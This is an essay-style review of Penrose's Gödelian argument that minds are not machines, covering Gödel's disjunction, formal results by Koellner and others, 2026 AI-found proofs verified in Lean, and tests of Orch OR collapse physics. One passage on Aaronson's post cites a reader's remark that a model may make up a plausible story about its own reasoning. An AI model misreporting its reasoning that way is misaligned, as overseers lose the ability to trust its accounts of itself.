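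In the 2025 blog post *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, Schwarz suggests that people's concept of mathematical knowledge is subtly inconsistent, much like their concept of truth. The inconsistency does no harm in most conversations, but he thinks no serious philosophical argument can rest on the concept. A reader of the post offered a variant of the argument in which K(X) means that a certain baby is ignorant of the fact that X. One can be ignorant only of facts, so K(X) still implies X. The first half of the reasoning then proves a sentence G that the baby is not ignorant of. This suggests that the problem comes less from knowledge than from truth, which any account of knowledge has to include.

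### Gödel's disjunction

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*, Gödel drew a more careful conclusion in his 1951 Gibbs Lecture at Brown University. He held that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or no human proof could ever settle certain diophantine problems, which concern whole-number solutions to equations. Both may be true.

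Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, sets out the proof that if the mind is equivalent to a machine, some problem is absolutely unsolvable. Suppose that some machine produces exactly the statements that an idealised human mind could prove, and that all of these are true. By Gödel's first theorem, there is then a truth of arithmetic that the machine never produces. The mind cannot prove this truth, since it can prove only what the machine produces. It cannot refute it either, since it would then have proved something false.

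Gödel's disjunction is much better supported than Penrose's conclusion. The proof assumes that human mathematics is sound, but it doesn't require anyone to know this, or to know which machine they might be, so it avoids Chalmers's contradiction. Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". However, it depends on an idealisation. If human mathematics contains an undiscovered error even in its ideal form, neither alternative follows. Koellner adds that, under the usual idealisation, the mind knows every truth of logic, although most of these have more symbols than the observable universe has particles.

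Gödel thought either alternative would count against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, it cannot be reduced to the brain, which seemed to him a finite machine made of neurons. If there are unsolvable problems, mathematics cannot be merely a human creation, because a creator "necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". This claim about creators is doubtful. Conway created the Game of Life without knowing what every pattern would do, and numbers, which Popper considered man-made, have consequences that nobody intended and that people may never discover.

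Gödel also said that if the mind were a machine, it would be unable to understand its own workings fully and would mistake this inability for inexhaustibility. Someone who always seemed able to go beyond any given system of rules could therefore still be following a system unknown to them. This is a rival explanation for the impression of inexhaustibility that persuaded Lucas and Penrose.

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he did not think he could prove either. The obstacle was the paradoxes that arise when concepts such as truth and provability apply to themselves. He told the logician Hao Wang that if somebody resolved them, "one would get a clear proof that mind is not machine". Koellner tests this hope in two papers.

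### What the mind could know about itself

The first paper uses a formal theory called EAT, which contains the axioms of arithmetic and rules for what the idealised mind can prove and for what is true. Its notion of truth applies only to sentences that do not themselves mention truth, which keeps the paradoxes out. The disjunction is a theorem of EAT. Earlier results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson concern three versions of mechanism:

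- Some machine is equivalent to the mind. Reinhardt proved that this is consistent with EAT.
- The mind knows that some machine is equivalent to it. Carlson proved in 2000 that this is consistent too.
- There is a particular machine that the mind knows to be equivalent to it. Reinhardt proved that this contradicts EAT.

So the mind could know that it is a machine without knowing which one, just as people can know that a safe has a combination without knowing what it is. It therefore matters whether an argument begins with "I know that I am F" or "I am F", because EAT rules out anyone's knowing that they are F but not their being F.

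An opponent of mechanism might add that an ideal mind can tell whether any given system is consistent. Koellner shows how much this would assume. His example is ordinary arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as an extra axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to a P-sentence, so if it were false, a finite calculation would reveal this and contradict the axiom. The system is therefore consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether it was. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A mind that could tell whether any system is consistent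 could settle every P-sentence, which no algorithm can do, so an argument that starts from this ability assumes its conclusion.

EAT cannot express Penrose's newer argument, which needs notions of truth and provability that apply to themselves. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, therefore constructs a theory called DTK, based on work by Feferman. DTK separates "determinate" sentences, which are true or false, from others such as "This sentence is not true", and its rule for inferring that people can know a sentence applies only to determinate ones. Gödel's disjunction is still provable in DTK, but Penrose's argument is invalid because it applies the rules for truth and knowledge to indeterminate sentences. Koellner also proves that DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of the disjunction when it concerns arithmetic. Adding stronger principles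 about what people can prove does not change this, and he gives reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would either.

Stern (2018), in *Proving that the Mind Is Not a Machine?*, does obtain a proof, using a theory of truth known as KF, which Maudlin has defended. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". In KF an "or" statement is true only if one of its parts is true, and neither L nor its denial is. So "L or not L" is not true, but any machine that uses ordinary logic will prove it. If such a machine were equivalent to the mind, people could prove "L or not L" too, and it would have to be true. So no such machine is equivalent to the mind.

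The proof is valid, given KF, but it gives Penrose little support. The mind differs from the machine here because the machine proves a law of logic that the mind cannot know. KF also proves that the mind is not a machine, but does not count that statement as true. In his other paper, Stern calls the argument intuitively implausible because it exploits a pathological feature of the theory.

### Difference without superiority

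Corradini and Galvan (2022) give the most sympathetic recent treatment of Penrose's argument in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*. They argue that the two steps Koellner rejects become legitimate if one interprets the relevant formulas as being about arithmetic. Their conclusion is weaker than Penrose's. A machine might still match everything people can know in arithmetic, but then people could know at least one truth outside arithmetic that the machine could not derive.

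Corradini and Galvan (2024) show in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* that any machine must differ from the mind in at least one of three ways. People may know some arithmetic that the machine cannot derive, the machine may derive some arithmetic that people cannot know, or people may know something outside arithmetic that the machine cannot derive. So the mind may differ from every machine without being better at mathematics. If a machine did go beyond people in arithmetic, people could not know that it was consistent.

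The natural candidate for the truth outside arithmetic is Penrose's conditional, "if I am F, then G(F′)", which is partly about the mind. It resembles McCullough's sentence about Roger Penrose, which other people can accept but Penrose cannot, because it is about him. A difference of this kind would not give people a theorem that computers lack. Corradini and Galvan conclude that minds and machines work in profoundly different ways, but their theorem is about which statements each can establish, and two quite similar reasoners could differ in that.

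Schwarz has extended the puzzle from knowledge to belief. If a machine's mathematical beliefs are consistent with ordinary arithmetic, they cannot include or imply the arithmetical formula that expresses their consistency. This seems to show that such a machine could not consistently believe in its own consistency. A reader objected that someone could believe "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" without believing the corresponding formula, which would be extremely long. Schwarz agreed that there was a gap. The objection may also leave room for people to trust their own reasoning, as Penrose thinks they do, because trust expressed in ordinary words may differ from the belief that leads to the contradiction.

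### The side that Penrose's picture takes

Penrose's original drawing of the three worlds reflects one of his prejudices, that no mathematical truth is in principle inaccessible to human reason. This means that there are no absolutely unsolvable problems. Gödel's disjunction leaves that question open, but combined with Penrose's assumption it implies that the mind surpasses every machine. Anyone who shares the prejudice and accepts that human mathematics is sound can therefore reach Penrose's conclusion directly, without supposing "I am F".

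The argument then depends on the prejudice, which Gödel's theorem doesn't support, because the theorem doesn't show that every truth is within reach. Penrose acknowledged in 1996 that if people followed a sound algorithm that they could not know to be sound, there would be an absolutely unsolvable problem. He also acknowledged that, put this way, such an algorithm did "not seem at all out of the question". He doubted it for reasons based on evolution and on how mathematicians work.

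The looser version of the drawing allows for truths that reason cannot reach, so one can believe in the Platonic world without sharing Penrose's view that there are no such truths. Unsolvable problems would even fit that world rather well, since truths that nobody could ever prove are hard to explain as products of the mind. Gödel used such problems to argue for Platonism. Penrose rules them out, so he cannot use that argument and has to rely on the success of physics and the experience of mathematicians instead.

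## The record of computers in mathematics and chess

The arguments from Gödel's theorem concern idealised mathematicians and machines with unlimited time. Penrose also made predictions about real computers, and these are easier to check.

### Forecasts from 1990

In his summary of *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose wrote that the outward signs of consciousness "could never even be properly simulated by mere computation". He later labelled this view C. It implies that a computer imitating a person could eventually be told apart from one. He applied it to the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing had suggested that by 2000 a computer might succeed 30 per cent of the time against an average interrogator after five minutes of questions. Penrose had longer and more searching conversations in mind, though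 he admitted that he had been vague about what would count as a "proper" pass. He guessed that no computer working on present principles would achieve one, at least in the foreseeable future.

He thought consciousness was an objective property that an interrogator can detect only indirectly, much as an astronomer estimates the mass of a distant star. Until somebody has a better theory of consciousness, he said, the case for taking a proper pass as a sign of understanding is "fairly strong", because people judge one another to be conscious mainly by conversation.

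The philosopher John Searle disagreed. He imagined sitting in a locked room and following English instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. He would answer questions in Chinese correctly without understanding them, so he concluded that a program could do the same. Penrose found this argument persuasive for the programs of the time, which answered simple questions about stories set in restaurants, but not conclusive for vastly more complicated programs.

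In *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, the science writer Roger Highfield (2026) says that chatbots "appear to have sailed through" Turing's game, but that seeming like a mind is not the same as having one. Penrose cannot easily say the same, because in 1990 he denied that computation could produce the outward signs of understanding. He could say that no chatbot has passed properly, since he never defined a proper pass. Or he could say that conversation is poor evidence of understanding, because chatbots learn from vast amounts of human writing and would resemble people whether or not they were conscious. The second answer is reasonable, but it concedes that computation can produce those outward signs.

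### Two chess positions

When Penrose wrote the summary, the chess computer Deep Thought had already beaten grandmasters. He granted that this looked like intelligent behaviour, but thought that computers relied on long calculation while people used "intuitive judgements" ("whatever they are!").

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose printed a position that Deep Thought had played badly. Black was ahead by two rooks and a bishop, but a wall of pawns kept Black's pieces away from the white king. White could draw by moving the king back and forth behind the wall. Deep Thought, playing White, used one of the pawns to capture a rook, which opened the wall and lost the game.

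The newly founded Penrose Institute published a similar puzzle in 2017. White has a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, but the king, queen and rooks are trapped at the side of the board. Only the bishops can move. They are all on dark squares, so they cannot attack White's pawns, which are on light squares, or White's king if it keeps moving diagonally from one light square to another. As long as White does not capture a rook, Black's other pieces stay trapped, and the game is a draw under the rule that ends it after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. White could even win if the bishops stopped guarding the square in front of White's most advanced pawn, which could then reach the far end of the board and give checkmate.

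According to ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)*, the institute's co-founder James Tagg said that the chess program Fritz looked twenty moves ahead, did three-quarters of a billion calculations and wrongly predicted a win. Futility Closet (2020) quotes Penrose's explanation that Fritz counted Black's extra pieces without understanding the position. He told *The Telegraph*, in remarks that GE repeated, that people can do things the most powerful supercomputers cannot. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* reports that the institute hoped to scan the brains of the fastest solvers to look for the origin of insight.

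Chess players and programmers were not impressed. In the forum thread *A chess problem solvable by intuition but not by computers* (2017), Mathieu Cloutier wrote that all modern engines would play the position correctly for both sides. An engine can misjudge who is winning and still play correctly, because White only has to move its king back and forth. In another thread, *Penrose Puzzle*, one contributor noted that all four of White's king moves draw, and the programmer H. G. Muller said that even an Arduino, a tiny computer used by hobbyists, could probably solve the problem with a suitable program.

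Muller's claim is plausible. Three bishops can occupy the 32 dark squares in 4,960 ways, and the white king has at most 64 squares, so there are fewer than 320,000 arrangements to check. A small program could check whether the king always has a safe light square to move to. Chess is a finite game, so an algorithm with enough time could play it perfectly, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to it.

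Penrose did identify a real difference between Fritz and a human player. Fritz searched twenty moves ahead, while the argument about light squares covers any number of moves, much as a proof that a computation never stops establishes more than watching it run for a year. He could also say that whoever wrote Muller's program would have supplied the understanding. This was a fair description of the engines of 1994, whose programmers decided how much each piece was worth. It is less true of AlphaZero, which learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, or of recent versions of Stockfish, which use a neural network. Learning does not guarantee that an engine will evaluate a position as strange as this one correctly, but these engines no longer rely mainly on chess rules of thumb that a person wrote down.

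### McCarthy's robot

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought programmers could give computers more than Penrose allowed. McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, sketched a robot that stores its beliefs, including some about itself, as sentences of logic. It would keep a journal of what it had done and believed, record how it had reached each conclusion, and answer questions such as "Why don't I believe P?"

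One of McCarthy's examples involves Gödel's second theorem. Suppose the robot wants to establish that it does not know somebody's telephone number and cannot work it out. An inconsistent set of beliefs implies everything, including every possible telephone number. So if the robot could prove that its beliefs do not imply the number, it would have proved that they are consistent, which the theorem rules out. McCarthy has the robot conclude only that if its beliefs are consistent, they do not imply the number. A formal system can likewise prove that if it is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true.

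McCarthy also thought that Penrose tacitly denied computers two kinds of reasoning that Penrose used himself. The first is reasoning about formal systems in general, but a program can also treat a system as an object and construct the system's Gödel sentence by following Gödel's method. The second is drawing conclusions that he might later withdraw, as when he prefers the simplest explanation. McCarthy pointed out that logicians had begun to formalise this kind of reasoning.

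This is a good answer to the suggestion that only people can step outside a system and examine it. It does not show how the robot could know its system is sound, but people have the same difficulty. But McCarthy was describing a design, and nobody could tell from it whether a program would ever be good at mathematics.

### Results from 2026

Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July 2026 Alpöge, who later released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, used the model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture says that if a polynomial map never flattens space, in a precise sense, another polynomial map can undo it.

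In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had found a new lower bound concerning the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude had been asked to resolve the hypothesis itself, and the bound was a by-product. It found the bound over two sessions, wrote it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it, which Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman did.

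The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Alpöge guided this work closely, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. Alpöge had been combining two ideas that worked in a simplified problem, and he steered Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. From there, he writes, "Claude began to leave me in awe." His example concerns an older argument by Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis for functions instead of whole numbers. That argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a root is repeated, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The new proof imitates multiplicity with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum over the numbers up to X.

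The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that current AI could not have found the proof on its own, and that Alpöge's months of guidance were essential (Marcus (2026), *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*). Alpöge's account supports the second point, although Alpöge also credits Claude with dozens of surprising steps.

People seem to have contributed much less to a result that Anthropic published on 2 December. In ordinary space, a rotation leaves its own axis in place. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space where lengths and angles are defined, similarly keeps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace within itself. An internal Claude model constructed an operator that does not. According to *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*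 (Go Check Yourself, 2026), Anthropic's researchers confirmed the work and improved its presentation. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has since published a step-by-step explanation, so people can follow the argument as well as check it.

### What the results test

These results are strong evidence against Penrose's forecast about outward behaviour, because he thought human understanding was most clearly beyond computers in proving hard theorems. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates expects people to look back on the Riemann proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. Others also underestimated computers. As late as July 2026, according to Mowshowitz, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until the 2040s.

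The human guidance gives Penrose a partial defence in the case of the Riemann hypothesis, since it could be argued that Alpöge understood where to look and Claude did the calculating. But choosing the length of the chain was not routine calculation, and the defence is weaker for the invariant subspace result. Nor could Claude have found such results by trying every possibility. With 100 different symbols, there are 10^2000 possible strings of a thousand symbols, and the formal version of the counterexample has 3,753 lines. A program that finds such a thing has to be extremely selective about where it looks. Computers now have something that does the same job as Penrose's "intuitive judgements", whatever he meant by the term.

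These results do not, however, test Penrose's claim that mathematical understanding lies beyond every algorithm. Both proofs exist in Lean, which is a known formal system. An idealised computer could find any theorem provable in Lean by going through all strings of symbols in order of length and checking whether each is a valid proof. It would eventually have found the Riemann hypothesis, even if Alpöge had proved it by hand. Any finite list of theorems follows from some formal system, if only one that has those theorems as its axioms. No such list can therefore show that its producer surpasses all algorithms, whether that is Claude, Gauss or the whole history of human mathematics. Deep Thought's blunder was not evidence for Penrose's claim either.

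The record does affect the plausibility arguments Penrose relied on where logic alone did not settle the matter. In the 1990s he asked how computers could strive for and approach a non-computable ideal. He also thought it far-fetched that a computational process with no special provision for advanced mathematics would be good at it. Claude learned mathematics along with many other subjects, and it is good at it. This doesn't show that human mathematicians are algorithms, but it makes that hypothesis less far-fetched than it was when he wrote.

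### Checking by machine

Penrose's robot mathematicians put a star on statements they regarded as unassailable, and he thought human mathematicians could reach the same kind of certainty. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), however, describes mathematicians who believe a proof is complete, discover a tiny error, rebuild the argument and then find more errors. Lean appeals to them because it reduces the need for this repeated checking. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean played a major role on both sides in September 2026, when rival teams announced progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

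In work on the invariant subspace problem, a specialist with decades of experience was evidently convinced of a wrong proof. In the 1980s, Per Enflo constructed an operator without invariant subspaces on a more general type of space than Hilbert space. In 2023, he and Charles Neville each released a paper arguing that no such operator exists on Hilbert space. Go Check Yourself points out that the new counterexample contradicts both papers.

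Penrose claimed that mathematicians can correct their errors, not that individuals are infallible, and here somebody did. But he rejected the idea that mathematicians share an obscure algorithm because they break proofs down into steps that anyone can see are correct, and nobody has done this for the Riemann hypothesis. The first version of the proof has 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. No human has read it through, according to McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, who quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Michael Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). By 22 November it ran to 265 pages and still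 depended on thirteen unproved hypotheses, which stand in for parts of the Lean proof.

Mathematicians nevertheless accept the theorem, with good reason. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked that the code compiles and that its conclusion exactly matches the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. They then ran the proof through several independently written checking programs. Rubinstein also checked all 175,187 files and found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. So people now know that a famous theorem is true by relying on a mechanical procedure, without the insight that Penrose thought such knowledge required.

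Human judgement still has a part in this. Experts had to confirm that Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it, because a checker would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. People also have to trust the axioms. Two of the checking programs come with a formal proof that they can never accept a false proof, but this guarantee is relative to set theory, so it depends on the same confidence in set theory that Boolos questioned in 1990. Penrose can fairly say that no checker removes the need for such confidence. But mathematicians' reasons for it, such as long experience without a contradiction, fall well short of certainty, and a computer could have them too.

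### Aaronson's comment and Penrose's recent remarks

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reconsidered Penrose's argument in *LLMs and self-referentiality* (Aaronson, 2026) on 1 September 2026, before the Riemann proof. He observes that *The Emperor's New Mind* and Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* reached opposite conclusions about AI but agreed that self-reference was crucial to it. Hofstadter thought self-reference was the secret of intelligence, and Penrose thought Gödel's use of it revealed something no program could capture. Yet engineers have built systems that outperform most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks, without needing to build in anything about self-reference. The systems can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem as a by-product of learning to discuss everything else.

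Aaronson compares this to set theory and to ordinary computers. The axioms of set theory can express facts about themselves, and programs on the first computers could read their own code, because both systems were general, not because anyone designed them for it. McCarthy had expected programmers to equip his robot for self-observation piece by piece, but on Aaronson's account this was unnecessary. One of Aaronson's readers, Alexis Hunt, objected that developers use models to supervise the training of other models, which is at least a limited form of self-examination. Hunt added that it is hard to tell whether a model is examining its own reasoning or making up a plausible story about it, and that the same may be true of people.

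Penrose could reply that he claimed that reflecting on any sound algorithm takes a person beyond it, not that self-reference had to be built in. Successful engineering does not refute that claim. Aaronson's comparison counts more strongly against the expectation that this limit would show up in what computers can do. Aaronson does not extend his verdict to consciousness, which he finds as mysterious as ever. He allows that, for all anyone knows, Penrose could be right that it involves exotic physics in the brain.

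Penrose has continued to defend that idea. In *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, a video that the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI) released on 6 November 2026, he explains to Zina Jarrahi Cinker why he believes consciousness goes beyond computable physics and how the collapse of the wave function might be involved. But the conversation took place in 2024, so it is not a response to any of the proofs of 2026.

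If Penrose accepted that computers can match everything mathematicians do, he could move from position C to position B, on which a computer could imitate a person perfectly without feeling anything. Collapse might still produce awareness. But he would lose his reason for thinking that the physics of collapse is non-computable, since he inferred this from the abilities of mathematicians, not from physical observations.

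## Laboratory tests of collapse and of quantum effects in the brain

Penrose inferred from what mathematicians can do that collapse is non-computable. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who objected that some program could reproduce everything a person says in a lifetime, doubted that any inference of this kind could work. Maudlin (1995), in *Between The Motion And The Act*, points out that physicists ultimately test their theories by the positions of things, such as an instrument's needle or the ink on a page. Gödel's theorem could therefore count against present physics only if it showed that some object, perhaps a mathematician's finger on a keyboard, moves in a way that present physics rules out.

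Maudlin thinks Penrose appears to show this only because he uses "computational" in two senses. A planet moves according to laws that a computer can simulate, but it does not compute its orbit. Similarly, a mathematician might understand a proof without following an algorithm for mathematics, even if the particles in her brain obey laws that a computer can simulate.

Maudlin also imagines a program that simulates every particle in Penrose's brain and monitors the simulated vocal cords for an announcement that a certain Turing machine will never stop. The program's output includes verdicts on Turing machines, so it has a Gödel sentence. But to accept that sentence, Penrose would have to vouch for a description of particles too long to read in a lifetime. A bigger brain would not help him, because simulating it would take a different and longer program.

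This is a strong objection to deducing new physics from Gödel's theorem. Penrose can still propose non-computable physics as a hypothesis, but then he needs evidence from matter and from brains. Experiments can test whether superpositions of heavy objects collapse as quickly as he predicts, and whether superpositions in neurons last long enough to affect brain function. His proposed mechanism fails if either answer is no, and even if both are yes, it will remain unclear whether mathematicians do anything non-computable.

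### The collapse formula

Penrose's cosmological argument suggested that gravity causes collapse but not when. For that he used the fact that general relativity provides no exact way to match the points of the two space-times that a superposed particle produces. This makes the energy of the superposition slightly uncertain. An unstable state with an uncertain energy, such as a radioactive nucleus, has a limited lifetime, and Penrose proposed that the superposition does too:

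τ ≈ ħ/E_G

Here τ is the average time to collapse, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π (about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds), and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two mass distributions, meaning the gravitational energy of what remains when one is subtracted from the other. The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi had reached the same formula earlier by a different route.

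Penrose's main collaborator on the brain is Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona. Hameroff and Penrose (2014) explain in *Consciousness in the universe* that for a rigid object in two places, E_G is the energy needed to pull one copy away from the other against their mutual gravity. They often use a collapse time of 25 milliseconds, the length of one cycle of a 40-per-second brain rhythm that they associate with consciousness. A collapse time of 25 milliseconds requires an E_G of 1.05 × 10^-34 ÷ 0.025, or about 4 × 10^-33 joules.

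This value of E_G is about a trillion times smaller than the typical thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature, and critics asked how so little energy could affect a protein. Hameroff and Penrose reply that E_G only determines how long the superposition lasts and does not push anything. This is reasonable, but their reply puts E_G at 10^-29 joules, and by their own formula a superposition with that energy would collapse in ten microseconds.

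To see how much matter has to be in superposition, consider a carbon nucleus, with a mass m of 2 × 10^-26 kilograms and a radius r of about 2.5 × 10^-15 metres. If it is in two places about one nucleus apart, E_G is roughly

Gm²/r = (6.7 × 10^-11) × (2 × 10^-26)² ÷ (2.5 × 10^-15) ≈ 10^-47 joules.

About 4 × 10^14 carbon nuclei would have to shift together for collapse to take 25 milliseconds. A diamond grain with that many atoms would be about 13 micrometres across. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that a single electron might stay in superposition for thousands of years, while a cat's superposition would collapse in far less than 10^-43 seconds.

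However, nuclei in a solid do not have such sharp positions. In a germanium crystal cooled with liquid nitrogen, each nucleus is spread over about 5 × 10^-12 metres, 2,000 times the radius of a carbon nucleus. A shift of 2.5 × 10^-15 metres therefore hardly changes where the mass is. When the displacement s is much smaller than the spread R, E_G falls to roughly Gm²s²/2R³. If the nuclei in the diamond grain were spread as widely as those in germanium, the grain would take about thirteen years to collapse instead of 25 milliseconds.

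Hameroff and Penrose say that a 10-micrometre crystal would take "some seconds, or perhaps minutes" to collapse, and they acknowledge large uncertainty about how far to spread out the nuclei. Physicists also use two conventions for E_G that differ by a factor of about 25. The formula makes a definite prediction only once both details are settled. An experimenter who wants a quick collapse has to move the object by more than the spread of its nuclei.

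### Looking for collapse under a mountain

In 2003 William Marshall, Christoph Simon, Penrose and Dirk Bouwmeester proposed putting a tiny mirror in a superposition of two places and watching for the superposition to collapse. *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues, 2021) gives the mirror's mass as about 10^-12 kilograms and says the collapse should take 2 to 13 milliseconds. Nobody has kept anything so heavy in superposition for so long. Physicists have held rubidium atoms in two places half a metre apart, but atoms are far too light for this test. They have put about 10^16 carbon atoms in diamond into a superposition, but the two positions were only 10^-11 metres apart and the state lasted about 10^-12 seconds.

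Donadi and colleagues looked for radiation that collapse should produce, so they did not have to create a superposition. Diósi had turned the collapse formula into a full theory in which collapse is a random process that goes on all the time and gives every particle tiny kicks. Charged particles radiate when they accelerate, so ordinary matter should give off a faint stream of X-rays and gamma rays. The 32 protons in a germanium nucleus are close enough together to radiate as a single charge, which multiplies the effect by 32² instead of 32.

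Researchers shielded a germanium detector with copper and lead at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where 1,400 metres of rock block nearly all cosmic rays. In about 62 days they counted 576 events in the energy range they analysed, compared with 506 predicted by their simulation of known radioactivity.

The expected radiation increases in proportion to 1/R³ as the spread R gets smaller. With R at 5 × 10^-12 metres, the value Penrose's recipe gives for this crystal, their formula gives about 144,000 events. Even if collapse caused all 70 unexplained events, R would have to be more than ten times larger. The team concluded with 95 per cent probability that R is greater than 5.4 × 10^-11 metres, and that Penrose's proposal "in the present formulation" was ruled out.

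Penrose's answer is that collapse, as he conceives it, doesn't accelerate particles and so produces no radiation. McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, explains that in Penrose's view collapse works retroactively. When a superposition ends, it becomes true that the particle had been near one place all along, so there is no jump to accelerate it. McQueen adds that nobody had been defending the combination of ideas that the experiment refuted. Critics had pointed out in 1990 that Diósi's theory would make matter noticeably radioactive if R were as small as a nucleus, and Diósi had responded by leaving R to be found by experiment.

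Penrose has not given retroactive collapse an exact mathematical form. McQueen finds this excusable, because the theories with exact equations have problems with radiation and relativity. But the lack of equations also makes Penrose's idea hard to test, and experiments like the one with the mirror are the main way to find out whether he is right.

Three people who worked on the 2021 experiment, including Diósi, now describe its result more narrowly. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) say in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* that the experiment excluded Diósi's dynamics combined with Penrose's recipe for the spread. They write that the formula for the lifetime "was not tested at all".

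Two later searches found no radiation from collapse. In 2022 the Majorana Demonstrator, which used a larger quantity of germanium, raised the lower limit on R to about 8.7 × 10^-11 metres. In 2026 XENONnT, a dark matter detector that uses liquid xenon, raised it to 4.5 × 10^-10 metres, which is more than the distance between neighbouring atoms in a germanium crystal. If mass is blurred over a distance that large, Diósi's theory treats a solid as almost smooth, and collapse becomes much slower. These results do not rule out the theory, but it may no longer explain why ordinary objects always have definite positions.

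All three searches assume that the kicks are equally strong at every frequency. A theory with weaker kicks at high frequencies would produce less radiation, but Curceanu and colleagues insist that its supporters would have to specify the frequencies and test the theory against other experiments.

### Collapse in microtubules

In 1989 Penrose suggested that collapse affects the brain through the growth of spines on nerve cells. Hameroff proposed microtubules instead, which he had studied for years. These are hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that form part of the internal skeleton of cells. Their walls are made of the protein tubulin, usually arranged in thirteen columns, and a neuron contains about a billion tubulins. Hameroff thought that microtubules process information, with each tubulin acting as a switch that responds to its neighbours. In the mid-1990s he and Penrose combined their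 ideas in a theory called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR.

According to Orch OR, signals arriving at a neuron set the states of its tubulins. Each tubulin has a small electric or magnetic dipole that can point either way along the tube, or both ways in superposition. The superposed tubulins carry out a quantum computation, and the superposition spreads to neighbouring neurons through gap junctions, which are channels that join cells directly. The superposition collapses when it reaches the lifetime given by the formula. The collapse is a moment of conscious experience, and the states it selects influence whether the neurons fire. The process repeats perhaps forty times a second.

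Hameroff and Penrose think that collapses happen everywhere in nature, each with a brief "proto-conscious" experience that has no meaning. This is close to the protomentality that Shimony had recommended to Penrose. Such an experience becomes a thought only in an organised, well-isolated system. Isolation matters because a superposition that involves the surroundings also includes their mass, so it collapses sooner, and the randomness of the surroundings hides any non-computable influence on the result.

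They calculate that collapse after 25 milliseconds requires a superposition of about 2 × 10^10 tubulins. The diamond example gives a similar figure of about 4 × 10^10 tubulins, because it involves 4 × 10^14 carbon nuclei and a tubulin has the mass of about 9,000 carbon atoms. If one tubulin in a thousand takes part, the superposition extends over 20,000 neurons, which is a plausible number for a conscious event.

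In 2022 Curceanu, Diósi and others worked out what the Gran Sasso limit means for this calculation, and Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022) gives their main results. If the nuclei shift by about their own size, as Hameroff and Penrose assume, more than 10^23 tubulins would have to act together, but the whole brain has only about 10^20. If whole proteins shift by about 3 nanometres, 10^12 tubulins would be enough. They would weigh about 2 × 10^-10 kilograms, nearly 200 times the mass of the mirror that physicists have not yet managed to put into superposition. The researchers concluded that Orch OR is "highly implausible" when based on the simplest theory of collapse, and said they would examine more complicated ones.

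Penrose can reject that calculation's value for R because it uses Diósi's theory, but he then has to use his own formula, which gives a result that is hardly better. If nuclei in tubulin are as blurred as those in cold germanium, his formula requires about 3 × 10^20 tubulins, still more than the brain contains. Nuclei in a warm protein are probably more blurred, which would raise the number further. Hameroff and Penrose get a much smaller number because they treat each nucleus as a sharp ball.

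They could avoid this problem by supposing that the nuclei shift by perhaps 10^-11 metres, which is farther than their blur. Some 10^13 or 10^14 tubulins would then be enough, and the brain has that many. But a larger shift makes the superposition harder to protect from its surroundings.

### Warm, wet and noisy

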